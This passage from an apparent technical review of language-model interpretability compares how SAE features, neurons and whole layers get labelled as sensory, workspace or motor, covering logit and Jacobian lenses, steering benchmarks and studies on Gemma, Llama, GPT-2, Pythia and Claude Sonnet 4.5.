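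*SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that do research on SAE features, measures detection without using the decoder. It takes texts that contain a concept and control texts that do not, and calculates the chance that a random text of the first kind activates the feature more than a random control. This chance, the AUROC, is 0.5 for a useless detector and 1 for a perfect one. The activation score is

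$$100 \times \max(0,\; 2\,\text{AUROC} - 1)$$

The benchmark scores steering separately, by how much more the model expresses the concept when the researcher raises the feature's activity. The hypothetical "Ireland" feature would now get full marks for detection, provided that someone thought to test it on Ireland. But the overall score averages the detection and steering scores with a third, which measures how prominently the feature is active compared with the rest of the dictionary, so a perfect detector with no effect on the output would still get 67 out of 100.

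Arad and her co-authors' output score can also miss features that affect the output. It counts only the single best token, so a feature that shared all the probability equally among 20 tokens would score about 0.05. A feature that works by making some words less likely would score about zero. A feature that promotes "days" only after "these" would also score about zero, because the prompt "In my experience," gives it no chance to act. The push is also larger than the strengths that worked best in most of their examples, which ranged from 0.2 to 6. The "primary" feature makes the model write as if "primary" had come before. An effect that can be stated in words like this is close to the definition of a motor role, but the feature scores near zero because the logit lens predicts a different effect.

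These problems matter most for features in the middle layers, which tend to score low on both measures. Arad and her co-authors plausibly suggest that such features play intermediate roles, but two low scores show only that 20 tokens matched neither the words that excite the feature nor the words it promotes on one prompt. A feature that represents the past tense, or who is speaking, could have a clear role and still score low on both. Lowe and Schall similarly left some cells in the frontal eye field unclassified.

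### Describing a feature by its effects

Researchers who want to label millions of features usually have a language model read the texts that activate each feature most and describe what they have in common. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., 2025) compares this method with two that start from the output. One gives the describing model the tokens that the logit lens ranks highest and lowest for the feature. The other raises the feature's activity on 32 random prompts and gives the describing model the tokens whose logits changed most.

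Each description was tested in two ways. For the input test, a language model read the description and wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passed if the first five activated the feature more on average. For the output test, the model generated text while steered with the described feature and, separately, with each of two random features. A judge model then chose which of the three sets of text fitted the description. Guessing would be right a third of the time.

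The sample contained about 12,000 units. Most were SAE features from Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-2 small, and the rest were neurons from a version of Llama. Descriptions based on activating texts did better on the input test, and descriptions based on outputs did better on the output test, often by 15 to 30 per cent. Combining the methods generally gave the best results on both tests. This is good evidence that the two kinds of description contain different information about the same unit.

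In one of their examples, a feature is active on sentences about competition in business and finance, and raising its activity makes the model write about war. Neither fact alone would lead anyone to guess the other, but together they suggest that the feature produces expressions such as "trade war" and "bidding war". The feature has both a sensory and a motor role, yet an input score based on matching tokens would probably be close to zero.

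Gur-Arieh and colleagues also studied "dead" features in Gemma-2, for which nobody had found an activating input. They used descriptions based on the features' outputs to look for texts that activate them, and succeeded for some of the features. Those features had seemed unresponsive only because researchers had not tried the right inputs, as with the worm neuron ALA.

*SAEExplainer* (2026) also reports an "input score" and an "output score", but these are grades for a description, calculated much as in the two tests above. A low output score there may only mean that the description was bad.

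### Reading a role from the weights

Liu and Deng assign roles without running the model on any text. They compare a feature's encoder column $e_i$ and its decoder row $d_i$ separately with the vectors the model itself uses for tokens:

$$\mathrm{rec}_i = W_E\, e_i, \qquad \mathrm{pred}_i = W_U^{\top}\,\mathrm{norm}(d_i)$$

$W_E$ is the embedding table and $W_U$ is the output matrix, so each formula gives one number per token in the vocabulary. The first formula identifies the tokens whose embeddings would activate the feature. The second is the logit lens, which Arad and her co-authors used to get their list.

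Liu and Deng call a feature semantic on one side if its highest scores on that side go to a coherent group of tokens. The top ten tokens must have similar spellings and similar embeddings, and the top 100 scores must be concentrated on a few tokens. In both Gemma-2 models, the share of features that pass on the decoder side is high in the early layers, low in the middle and high again at the end, and the encoder share follows nearly the same curve. In Llama-3.1-8B, the decoder share starts near zero and climbs to over 50 per cent at the last layer, while the encoder share starts very high and is negligible after the first third of the layers. Around layer 11, where the curves cross, fewer than 1 per cent of features pass on either side.

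This is probably because Gemma ties its embeddings, using the same vectors to read tokens in and to score them at the end. Suppose an early feature detects the word "cold". Its encoder column lies close to the embedding of "cold". In Gemma's SAEs, a feature's decoder row points in much the same direction as its encoder column (the average cosine is about 0.8 in most layers and 0.55 in some early ones), so the decoder row also lies fairly close to that embedding. Because that embedding is also the output vector for "cold", the logit lens returns "cold", and the early detector looks like a predictor. Such features produce the left arm of the U, while late features that do predict "cold" produce the right arm.

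Llama-3.1-8B uses separate vectors for reading a token and predicting it, and its SAE's encoder columns and decoder rows are also less alike than in the models that tie the two vectors. The output of an early feature that detects "cold" need not resemble the output vector for "cold", so only the encoder side shows what the feature does. Liu and Deng compared just two families of models, whose SAEs also differ in size and training, so they have not isolated tying as the cause, though the geometry makes that explanation convincing.

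The input score of Arad et al. compares a feature's activating tokens with its logit lens tokens. This may work for early detectors only because Gemma's input and output embeddings are tied. In a model with untied embeddings, such as Llama-3.1-8B, the same score would probably be low even for excellent detectors in the early layers.

The two studies' findings on early features in Gemma can both be true, though they seem to disagree. Arad and her co-authors give these features output scores near zero, while Liu and Deng found that removing semantic features at layer 5 of Gemma-2-9B changed the favoured token's logit by a median of 1.36. A change of that size multiplies or divides the token's odds by about 4, which could mean going from one in a million to four in a million. An output score based on probability would hardly reflect such a small change in probability.

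The number of features that count as semantic depends heavily on where Liu and Deng set the cut-offs, because all three measures vary continuously, with no gap between features that pass and features that fail. For the decoder side, they set each cut-off at the median for the layer two thirds of the way through the model. At most half the features in that layer can pass each test, and one in eight would pass all three if the measures were independent. They also tried other percentiles, with higher percentiles making the test stricter. The table gives the average share of semantic features over all layers.

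| Percentile used for the cut-offs | Gemma-2-2B, decoder side | Gemma-2-9B, decoder side | Llama-3.1-8B, decoder side | Llama-3.1-8B, encoder side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 50.4% | 50.5% | 33.4% | 12.5% |
| 50 | 24.0% | 25.6% | 20.8% | 8.9% |
| 75 | 9.9% | 10.0% | 6.9% | 3.2% |

The claim that a quarter of Gemma's features are semantic therefore reflects the choice of cut-off more than a property of Gemma. The shape of the curves is much more reliable. Across this range of cut-offs, the ranking of layers on the decoder side kept a correlation of at least 0.95 with the original ranking, though on the encoder side the correlation fell as low as 0.72, for Gemma-2-2B.

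A language model judged whether each feature's top five tokens shared a meaning, and its judgments agreed closely with the weight-based labels (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, averaged 0.83). But Liu and Deng included only features that had passed all three tests or failed all three, so the agreement confirms that the extremes differ but is little evidence about where to set the cutoff between them.

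### Features that redirect attention

A feature's decoder row can also affect the next layer's attention heads. Each head multiplies the residual stream by one matrix to get queries and by another to get keys, and Liu and Deng apply the same matrices to single features:

$$q_i^{(h)} = \mathrm{norm}(d_i)\,W_Q^{(h)}, \qquad k_j^{(h)} = \mathrm{norm}(d_j)\,W_K^{(h)}, \qquad s_{ij}^{(h)} = \frac{q_i^{(h)}\cdot k_j^{(h)}}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

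The score $s_{ij}$ measures how strongly head $h$ would connect a position where feature $i$ is active to an earlier position where feature $j$ is active. Here $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of the query and key vectors. Liu and Deng convert the scores into shares of attention, as the head would, and identify two kinds of feature. A query specialist gives more than 95 per cent of its attention to ten other features in at least one head. A key hub receives an average of more than 25 per cent of the attention of the ten features that attend to it most, again in at least one head.

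By this standard, 54 per cent of features in Gemma-2-9B are query specialists, against 10 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B. Key hubs are rarer, at 6 and 1 per cent. The method may account for much of the difference between the models, because it makes every feature compete with the whole dictionary, although only a few hundred might be active in real text. Llama's dictionary has 32,768 features and Gemma's has 16,384. A larger dictionary may also split one role among several features, none of which passes the threshold alone.

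The ablations are more persuasive than the counts. Liu and Deng removed query specialists, using matched controls as they had when checking the logit lens, and measured how much the attention pattern changed in the predicted head. The specialist had a larger effect than its control in 93 to 100 per cent of pairs, typically by a factor of about 100.

Key hubs also had larger effects than their controls in 88 to 98 per cent of pairs, but the effects were small. In every layer, removing a hub changed the average attention from later positions by a median of at most 0.3 percentage points. Because Liu and Deng again used the prompts that activated each feature most, and the most favourable heads, it is still unclear how much a single hub affects what the model writes.

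Steering attention is neither a sensory nor a motor role. For example, a feature might make the current position attend to the most recent personal name. Its effect is specific, but nobody could list the words it promotes without knowing the name. The feature changes where information comes from, and other components supply the content. It may also have a sensory role, since something in the text must activate it.

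A feature can belong to both of Liu and Deng's groups. Semantic features in Gemma tend to have somewhat weaker attention scores than the others, but the two distributions overlap substantially. In the early layers of Llama, features that recognise tokens can even have stronger attention scores than the rest.

### Labels for neurons

Before SAEs became common, researchers gave similar labels to neurons. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) compares each neuron's output weights with the output vector of every token in the vocabulary. For most neurons, the similarities look like random scatter. A prediction neuron has a few very high values (high kurtosis with positive skew), so it promotes a small set of tokens, such as second-person pronouns. A suppression neuron has a few very low values (high kurtosis with negative skew), so it suppresses a small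 set of tokens, such as numbers between 1700 and 2050, which usually stand for years. A partition neuron has a wide spread of values (high variance) and divides much of the vocabulary into tokens it promotes and tokens it suppresses.

Prediction and suppression neurons occur in the later layers, usually with the suppression neurons last. All three types are motor labels, which don't depend on what activates the neuron.

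Gurnee and his co-authors also found neurons whose effects are not tied to particular tokens. Some act through the final normalisation and make the whole distribution of next tokens more or less spread out. This is a motor role, since one can state the effect (the model becomes less or more certain), but a score based on favoured tokens would not detect it. Others control how much an attention head attends to the first token in the text, which in effect turns the head on or off. These neurons resemble the SAE features that redirect attention.

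Gurnee and colleagues compared five copies of GPT-2 that differed only in their random starting weights, to see whether a neuron's role is a matter of chance. They recorded every neuron on 100 million tokens and looked for pairs in different copies that were active on the same text. As a baseline, they repeated the comparison with random directions in place of neurons. In the medium-sized model, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (1.3 per cent) had a correlation at least 0.5 above the baseline, compared with about 4 per cent in the small model. These "universal" neurons usually have clear meanings. Some respond to a particular letter, some to the token after a comma, and some to medical text. For nearly all the others, what a neuron responds to depends on the random starting weights.

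A follow-up, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), reports that setting universal neurons to zero changes the model's predictions, while zeroing all the others changes them very little. The second result is surprising if universal neurons are as rare as Gurnee and his co-authors found, because the model would then hardly need most of its neurons. It would be good to see this result replicated before relying on it.

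A different set of labels comes from comparing what a neuron reads with what it writes. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, studied the gated neurons of newer models, which have two sets of reading weights. Leaving out offsets, such a neuron adds this vector to the residual stream:

$$\mathrm{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}}\cdot x)\,(w_{\text{in}}\cdot x)\;w_{\text{out}}$$

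Swish is a function whose output is near zero for negative inputs and roughly equal to the input for positive ones. Gerstner and Schütze sort neurons by the cosines between each neuron's three weight vectors, and treat a cosine as nonzero if it is above 0.5 or below -0.5.

| Cosine of $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ | $w_{\text{gate}}$ also lines up with $w_{\text{out}}$ | $w_{\text{gate}}$ does not |
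|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | Enrichment | Conditional enrichment |
| Below −0.5 | Depletion | Conditional depletion |
| In between | Proportional change | Orthogonal output |

Enrichment neurons detect a direction in the residual stream and add more of it, while depletion neurons remove some of the direction they detect. Conditional enrichment and depletion neurons do this when a second condition holds, for example when the model predicts a verb. Orthogonal output neurons write a direction unlike either of the two they detect.

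In all 12 models Gerstner and Schütze examined, conditional enrichment neurons dominate the layers just before the middle, and the last layers tend towards depletion. In Llama-3.2-3B, a quarter of all neurons write along a direction they detect, and in layers 7 to 11 half do. The cosine cut-off of 0.5 also affects these figures. In a space of about 3,000 dimensions, the cosine of two random directions is typically around 0.02, so a cosine of 0.4 is far above chance, yet a neuron with that value may count as orthogonal. Gerstner and Schütze noticed that many of the neurons they classed as orthogonal lean towards enrichment or depletion.

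An enrichment neuron reads and writes nearly the same thing, but that does not make it a mixed unit. It reads the residual stream, which by the late layers consists largely of the model's own guesses. Gerstner and Schütze describe a neuron near the end of OLMo-7B that is active when the stream already points to "review" as the next word, and that makes "review" more likely still. The text need not contain the word. The neuron has a clear motor role, but it responds to a prediction rather than to something the network has received.

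A label based on a neuron's weights can also be wrong in particular contexts. One depletion neuron in OLMo-7B normally weakens the prediction "again". But when "again" is already slightly likely, the neuron's gate is slightly negative, so Swish returns a small negative number and the neuron strengthens the prediction instead.

Gerstner and Schütze chose examples they expected to be interpretable, and they had not yet tested the classes by ablation. The pattern over layers may not apply to older models. In GPT-2, whose neurons have no gate, depletion neurons occur mostly in the early layers.

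### Steering as a test of the output label

If output features drive what a model writes, steering with them should work better than steering with other features. Arad and her co-authors first counted how often tokens from a feature's list appeared in 20 tokens of steered text. The average count was 0.5 to 0.6 for all features and 1.1 to 1.4 for those with output scores above 0.9. Removing the same number of features at random instead made no significant difference. But this test is close to circular, because the output score already measures whether steering makes a token from the same list more likely.

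AxBench, a benchmark for comparing steering methods, gives a more independent test. It pairs concepts with SAE features from layers 20 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B. A language model gives each steered text three ratings from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, being fluent and following the instruction. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a method cannot score well just by repeating a word related to the concept.

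AxBench reported scores of 0.191 and 0.140 for SAE features at the two layers. Arad et al. kept only features with an output score of at least 0.1 and got 0.546 and 0.470, which they describe as a two- to threefold improvement. However, their own run without the filter already scored higher than AxBench's, at 0.293 and 0.387, perhaps because they sampled different instructions or because the rating model is inconsistent. Compared with that run, the filter improved the scores by factors of 1.9 and 1.2.

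The filter also discards concepts along with their features, so the filtered average probably covers an easier set of concepts than the averages for other methods. Asking for the concept in the prompt scores 1.07 at both layers. The output score helps to pick features that steer well, but less than the headline figure suggests.

Choosing features by their activity alone works less well. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, examined methods that rank features by how differently they respond to wanted and unwanted text. They kept the top 50 features and replaced the next 50 with a random selection from ranks 50 to 150. Some of the resulting sets steered better than the original top 100.

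Many of the overlooked features have directions similar to those of the top-ranked ones, so Liu and colleagues added features with similar directions to the set. With one ranking method, this raised the success rate at making Llama-2-7B's text less toxic from 80.8 to 85.3 per cent, but it made almost no difference in Gemma-2-2B (73.77 and 73.79 per cent). A feature's activity is a useful first guess at whether it will steer the model, but selecting by activity misses some features that work.

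Similar directions also make it harder to draw conclusions about one feature from steering. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar et al., 2026) measured the smallest push that raised a model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points, using features that were more active on safety-related prompts and had already passed an output filter. Features with many close neighbours in the decoder tended to need a smaller push. The rank correlation was −0.546 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B but only −0.288 at the same layer of Gemma-2-2B, and it faded in the deepest layers tested.

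Khan and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. If two decoder rows have a cosine of 0.4, pushing 5 units along one also moves the activity 2 units along the other. When a feature in a crowded region is steered, part of the effect may therefore come from its neighbours, and the motor role that steering reveals may belong to the group more than to the single feature.

Their results also raise a doubt about steering with large pushes. In Llama-3.1-8B, all 300 selected features passed the output filter, and all 300 raised refusals by the required amount once the push was large enough. All of them may contribute to refusal, but the controls did not include steering along random directions, so perhaps almost any strong disturbance would make this model refuse more often. Liu and Deng's ablations are less open to this doubt because they have matched controls and remove only activity that was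 already present.

Steering can also have unintended effects. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) cites earlier work in which steering with SAE features improved a model's safety behaviour but worsened its performance on unrelated tasks. The paper tries to predict such side effects in advance for 300 features at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Side effects matter for labelling features as well as for practical use, because a feature that promotes "hair" but disturbs much else has a less specific motor role than one would infer from its output score.

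## Sensory, middle and motor layers in language models

Scoring features one at a time takes many runs of a model, whereas a unit's layer is already known. If early layers handled only the input and late layers only the output, the layer would be enough to label a unit. The way input and output scores change with depth in Gemma suggests that this is at least partly true, and several research groups have tried to divide whole models into regions on this basis.

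### Neurons that join tokens and neurons that spell out words

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, proposed an early division of this kind. They wanted to make neurons easier to interpret, so they trained models with a different nonlinear function in the MLP, the softmax linear unit (SoLU):

$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x) = x * \mathrm{softmax}(x)$$

Here $*$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, with most of the total going to the largest numbers. SoLU turns (4, 1, 4, 1) into roughly (2, 0, 2, 0), leaves (4, 0, 0, 0) almost unchanged, and shrinks (1, 1, 1, 1) to a quarter of its size. Because SoLU shrinks a feature spread thinly over many neurons much more than a feature on one neuron, training favors putting each feature on its own neuron.

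In blinded tests, evaluators spent a minute or two on each neuron. They found a plausible explanation for about 60 per cent of neurons in SoLU models of up to 40 layers, compared with about 35 per cent in ordinary models. The gain was much smaller in the largest model, which had 64 layers: 42 per cent compared with 33 per cent.

Elhage and his co-authors had made almost no progress with early neurons in ordinary models, but they could interpret many of them in the SoLU models. Early neurons often join tokens into meaningful units. One fires on "ing" when it completes "Trend|ing", where the bar separates two tokens. Three others fire on the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans respectively, but not in English. Neurons in the middle layers tend to represent more abstract things. One fires on numbers only when they are counts of people.

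Late neurons often do the reverse of early ones and break words back into tokens. In the last layer, one neuron fires on "st" and makes "rag" more likely as the next token, which helps the model write "st|rag|glers". Another fires on "n" and promotes "app", for "n|app|ies". The whole word seems to be determined already, before the model outputs it one token at a time.

Elhage and colleagues call this picture very preliminary, and they chose examples instead of counting the types of neuron in each layer. After publication, they added a warning that a neuron's strongest responses are a poor guide to its weaker ones. The late neurons are also not purely motor. The "stragglers" neuron has an easily stated effect, but it activates only when the current token is "st", so someone who looked only at what activates it could mistake it for an "st" detector.

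### The Jacobian lens

Comparing layers requires a tool that works at every depth, but the logit lens is unreliable in early layers because it assumes that every layer represents a token by the same direction as the last layer does. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) developed the Jacobian lens at Anthropic to correct for this. Most of the results in their paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, are for the company's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

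Let $h_{\ell,t}$ be the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and token position $t$. If someone adds a small vector $\delta$ to it, the change passes through the remaining layers, and the final residual stream at position $t'$, which may be the same position or a later one, changes by approximately

$$\Delta h_{\text{final},t'} \approx \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\,\delta$$

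The fraction is a matrix of derivatives, called a Jacobian. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ gives the change in coordinate $i$ of the final vector for each unit of change in coordinate $j$ at layer $\ell$. This matrix differs from text to text, so Gurnee, Sofroniew and their co-authors average it over positions and over 1,000 text samples of 128 tokens each:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

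To read a layer, they apply this average in place of all the remaining layers and then apply the output matrix $W_U$, written here with one row per token:

$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Setting $J_\ell$ to the identity matrix gives the logit lens. Each row of $W_U J_\ell$ is the lens vector of one token, a direction at layer $\ell$ that on average makes the model more likely to produce that token, now or later.

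Averaging over texts separates a general readiness to output a word from how the model uses it in a particular text. It can also hide strong effects. Suppose a direction raises the logit of "Paris" by 2 in half of all texts and lowers it by 2 in the rest. The direction has a large effect in every text, but the average is zero, so the lens shows nothing. A layer can therefore influence the output even when the lens reading is blank.

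The lens also behaves predictably near the end of the network. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so at a single position the Jacobian is a product with one factor for each remaining layer:

$$\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}} = (I + A_{\text{final}})\cdots(I + A_{\ell+1})$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix and $A_k$ is the derivative of what layer $k$ adds. The product has fewer factors at later layers and none at the final layer, where the lens becomes the logit lens and reads out the model's actual prediction. This method will therefore always find something like a motor region at the end of a transformer, and can only measure how wide that region is.

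In one example, they asked Sonnet 4.5 to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while silently working out 3² − 2. They applied the lens at the token "ook" in "crookedly". The middle layers held the steps of the calculation, which never appeared in the text. Their readings included "arithmetic" and "math" at first, then "nine", then "seven". In the final layers, the reading changed to "edly", the next token of the sentence being copied.

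On six sets of such problems with known intermediate steps, the Jacobian lens found the steps more reliably than the logit lens, though the margin was modest on two sets. On problems that need two steps, removing the Jacobian lens's directions also disturbed the output about twice as much as removing the logit lens's directions. This is good evidence that the Jacobian lens finds directions the model uses, at least in the layers where its readings make sense.

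### Where the regions begin and end

Gurnee, Sofroniew and their co-authors divide Sonnet 4.5 into a sensory region, a middle region they call the workspace, and a motor region. The boundaries lie near L38 and L92, where the numbers are percentages of the model's depth. In a 60-layer model, they would fall at about layers 23 and 55.

The scale is also coarse, because the analysis uses 25 evenly spaced layers, about 4 points apart. Nine are before L38, 14 are between L38 and L92 inclusive, and only 2 are after L92.

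The first evidence for the division is a matrix of similarities between layers. For each layer, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues measure how similar every token's lens vector is to every other token's, then compare these patterns between layers using centred kernel alignment. Layers in the first third of the model resemble one another, as do those in a long middle block and those in a short final block. They note that some models change more gradually or have smaller blocks within the large ones, and that using only a sample of layers makes the boundaries between blocks look sharper than they are.

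Four other measures change at about the same depths.

| Measure | First third | Middle | Last few layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: how often the lens's top tokens include the one the model predicts next | Near zero | Rises slowly | Rises steeply |
| Excess kurtosis: how far a few tokens stand out from the rest | Near zero | High | Falls |
| Persistence: how often the same top token recurs at nearby positions, compared with shuffled positions | Near chance | High | Falls back towards chance |
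| Dimensionality: the share of the stream's dimensions needed to capture the variation among lens vectors | Small | Large | Larger still |

High persistence in the middle layers suggests that they represent content that lasts longer than one token, such as the topic of a passage. Persistence falls and accuracy rises in the last layers, which suggests that the lens decodes a different next token at each position there.

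All of the measures, like the similarity matrix, come from the same lens, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Low dimensionality in the early layers could explain the other early results. If the lens vectors of a hundred thousand tokens all lie in a small part of the space, the lens can hardly distinguish the tokens, so its readings will be inaccurate and few tokens will stand out. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge that the lens may fail in the first third of the model, where it has the most layers to replace.

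Little can be read from the early layers with the lens, but these measures also do not test whether those layers are sensory. Calling them sensory assumes that layers without readable output content must be dealing with the input.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues admit that they drew the second boundary partly after the fact and have no principled definition of what separates a workspace representation from a motor one. The model's next token sometimes appears in the middle layers too.

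One of their own experiments suggests that preparation for output starts well before L92. They gave the model sentences that implied a country without naming it, such as one that implied France by mentioning croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. In one condition the model had to name the implied country, and in the other it had to name a different one. They then removed the implied country's lens vector at either L38 to L54 or L75 to L92.

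Removing the vector at the later layers made the model less likely to say "France" under both instructions, as expected if those layers prepare the word. Removing it at the earlier layers hardly affected naming, but made the model about five times as likely to say "France" when it was supposed to avoid it. An equally large change that removed a different country's vector made this error only slightly more common.

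The experiment used 63 items that the model had handled well under both instructions. The paper's boundaries place all the layers involved in the workspace, yet the direction for "France" seems to help the model keep track of the implied country in one part of the workspace and produce the word in another. Producing the word is a motor role, and it begins by L75, which is hard to reconcile with a motor region that begins after L92.

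### A test that does not use the lens

To check the first boundary independently, Gurnee, Sofroniew and their co-authors gave the model ambiguous words. They took 16 pairs of country names and 40 sentences, such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" followed by a country. In place of the country's embedding they put a mixture of two:

$$e = (1-\alpha)\,e_B + \alpha\,e_A$$

At $\alpha = 0$ the model receives country B, at $\alpha = 1$ it receives country A, and at values in between it receives something that is neither. They varied $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 and recorded the residual stream at that position in every layer. Then they measured how far the stream had moved from its value for B towards its value for A:

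$$s_\ell(\alpha) = \frac{\big(h_\ell(\alpha)-h_\ell(0)\big)\cdot\big(h_\ell(1)-h_\ell(0)\big)}{\lVert h_\ell(1)-h_\ell(0)\rVert^2}$$

This share is always 0 for pure B and 1 for pure A. If a layer passed the mixture on unchanged, $s$ would equal $\alpha$, and the early layers come fairly close to this. From about L38 onwards, $s$ stays near 0 or near 1 and switches between them at a threshold value of $\alpha$, as if the input were a single country rather than a mixture.

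This is better evidence for a sensory region than the four measures, because it shows that early activity changes in proportion to the input. Physiologists use a similar method to separate two things that normally go together. Here, those are the input and the model's interpretation of it, both of which are determined by the word "France" in ordinary text.

The change is more gradual than a single boundary at L38 implies. A follow-up analysis measured the transition width, which is how much $\alpha$ must increase for the share to rise from 10 to 90 per cent. A layer that passed the mixture on unchanged would have a width of 0.8. The measured width falls steeply between about L21 and L42, so layers well before L38, the supposed start of the workspace, already sharpen the distinction.

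When the mixture is most ambiguous, different parts of the activity settle on one country at different depths. Halfway through the model, the part along the lens vectors is close to one country or the other in most trials, while much of the rest is still in between and settles only in later layers. Activity at a single depth can therefore follow the mixed input in some directions and a definite interpretation in others.

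The experiment is also limited because it tested only country names and used blends of two embeddings, which the model never receives in normal use. Repeated nonlinear steps can also sharpen a graded signal gradually, without any layer having a special function. The sharpening is real, but it would take tests on more kinds of input to show that it marks a general change in what the layers do.

### What outside researchers found

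The word "workspace" comes from global workspace theory. In this theory, the brain has many specialised processes working in parallel, and information becomes conscious when it enters a shared space that all of them can read. Anthropic invited comments from several experts, including Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory (*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026).

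They describe a process in the brain called ignition, in which activity suddenly grows and spreads about a quarter of a second after a stimulus that someone consciously notices. If the stimulus goes unnoticed, the activity stays local and dies away. A stimulus exactly at the threshold of being noticed causes ignition on some trials but not on others.

In their first draft, Dehaene and Naccache objected that nobody had shown anything like ignition in the model, and they proposed presenting stimuli of graded strength. They received the results from the blended embeddings after that draft, and they accept that the later layers move quickly to an all-or-none choice. Activity in the middle layers follows the model's interpretation more closely than it follows the raw input.

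They also point out a difference from the brain. Their theory predicts that the brain has workspace neurons with their own anatomy, including long fibres that connect distant areas. In the language model, the workspace consists of directions in the same units that carry everything else, so Sonnet 4.5 may have no distinct workspace neurons.

The same collection includes a commentary by Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind. He replicated some of the findings on a model with public weights, which matters because outsiders cannot examine the weights of Claude models.

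An informal analysis of another open model, Gemma-4-31B, also found three blocks in the similarity matrix, with the first boundary at layer 25, but the early block seems to be an artefact of how the matrix measures similarity. The strongest directions in the early layers each add a tiny amount to the logits of a vast number of tokens, most of which hardly ever occur. Because the matrix weights all tokens equally, early layers look alike when they share this diffuse effect, which barely affects what the model writes. If the same is true of Sonnet 4.5, its early block would be weak evidence for a region with its own function.

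An informal attempt to replicate the results in GPT-2 was less successful. The logit lens was better than the Jacobian lens at ranking the model's most likely next token at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. The replication used 30 texts at first and later 150, while Anthropic used 1,000. The small sample probably does not fully explain the result, because the Jacobian lens beat the logit lens at finding intermediate steps in Sonnet 4.5 when it used as few as 10 texts.

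The choice of test matters more. In Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian lens is also worse than the logit lens at predicting the next token through most of the network. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues consider this a strength because they want to see what the model is processing, which next-token predictions can obscure. The GPT-2 result therefore doesn't contradict theirs.

A second GPT-2 result is harder to dismiss. The lens averages effects over later positions, so it should predict tokens further ahead well, but at the layer tested it was worse at every distance up to five tokens. GPT-2 may be too small to hold much content it isn't about to output, or the lens may work less generally than its inventors hope. Neither GPT-2 result shows whether the model has three regions.

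### Early features that return late

Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, found a pattern that a simple sequence from sensory to motor layers doesn't predict. They recorded the activity of Pythia-12B, an open 36-layer model, at the last token of 26,074 multiple-choice questions. They trained each SAE on a single layer and then measured how active its features were in every other layer.

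Features from layers 0 and 2 were strongly active at the start of the network, faded through the middle, and partly returned near the output. Features from layers 10 and 15 were active mainly near the layer where the SAE was trained, and features from layer 30 stayed active across the upper layers. Sawmya and colleagues suggest that the first and last layers both represent details of individual tokens. That would fit the neurons in the SoLU models, which combine tokens into words in the early layers and convert words back into tokens in the late layers.

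If this is right, a single direction can help read a token in the early layers and help write one in the final layers. Researchers would call the direction sensory if they found it at layer 2 and motor if they found it at layer 36.

However, the SAEs were very small, with 512 features and only one active at a time, which suits broad topics better than fine distinctions. When a feature from layer 2 is active at layer 36, the activity there is closer to that feature than to the other 511, but the model may not be using the feature again. Settling this would require removing that feature's direction at both layers and comparing the effects.

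Sawmya and colleagues also compared whole layers, using the cosine similarity of their activity, and found three blocks: layers 1 to 3, layers 4 to 35, and layer 36 alone. The boundaries are about 8 and 97 per cent of the way through the model, compared with 38 and 92 per cent in Sonnet 4.5. The two studies used different models and different measures, as the Sonnet 4.5 study compared the activity's average effect on the output rather than the activity itself. Both found a large middle region, but a unit at 20 per cent of the depth would be in the middle block under Sawmya and colleagues' scheme and in the first block under the other.

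### From the layer to the unit

Even if everyone agreed on the boundaries between sensory, middle and motor layers, that wouldn't establish the role of each unit within them. A unit in a motor layer need not be a motor unit, just as a cell in the frontal eye field, an area that helps to move the eyes, need not be a movement cell.

The results for Sonnet 4.5 show that this inference can fail badly. At any point in the workspace layers, about 25 lens vectors are active above chance, and together they account for at most 10 per cent of the variation in activity. The rest, at least 90 per cent, is outside the workspace as the lens defines it.

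Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues sorted SAE features in a similar way. They applied the lens to each feature's decoder row and again used kurtosis to measure how far a few tokens stood out. For each feature with high kurtosis, they took the texts that activated it most and checked how often the next token in the text was among the feature's ten highest-scoring tokens. They called the feature motor if this happened more than 10 per cent of the time, and described the other high-kurtosis features as workspace-like.

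One workspace-like feature favours "limit" in several spellings and languages. It is active on phrases such as "strictly positive" and "in the range of 0, 1", where the model is not about to write "limit". Its kurtosis is 20.9, higher than that of about 99.9 per cent of features. Another feature responds to the loop variable in a certain kind of program, and a third to the first digit of a page range in a citation. These two have kurtosis values of 0.3 and 0.5, and the tokens they favour are unrelated to what activates them.

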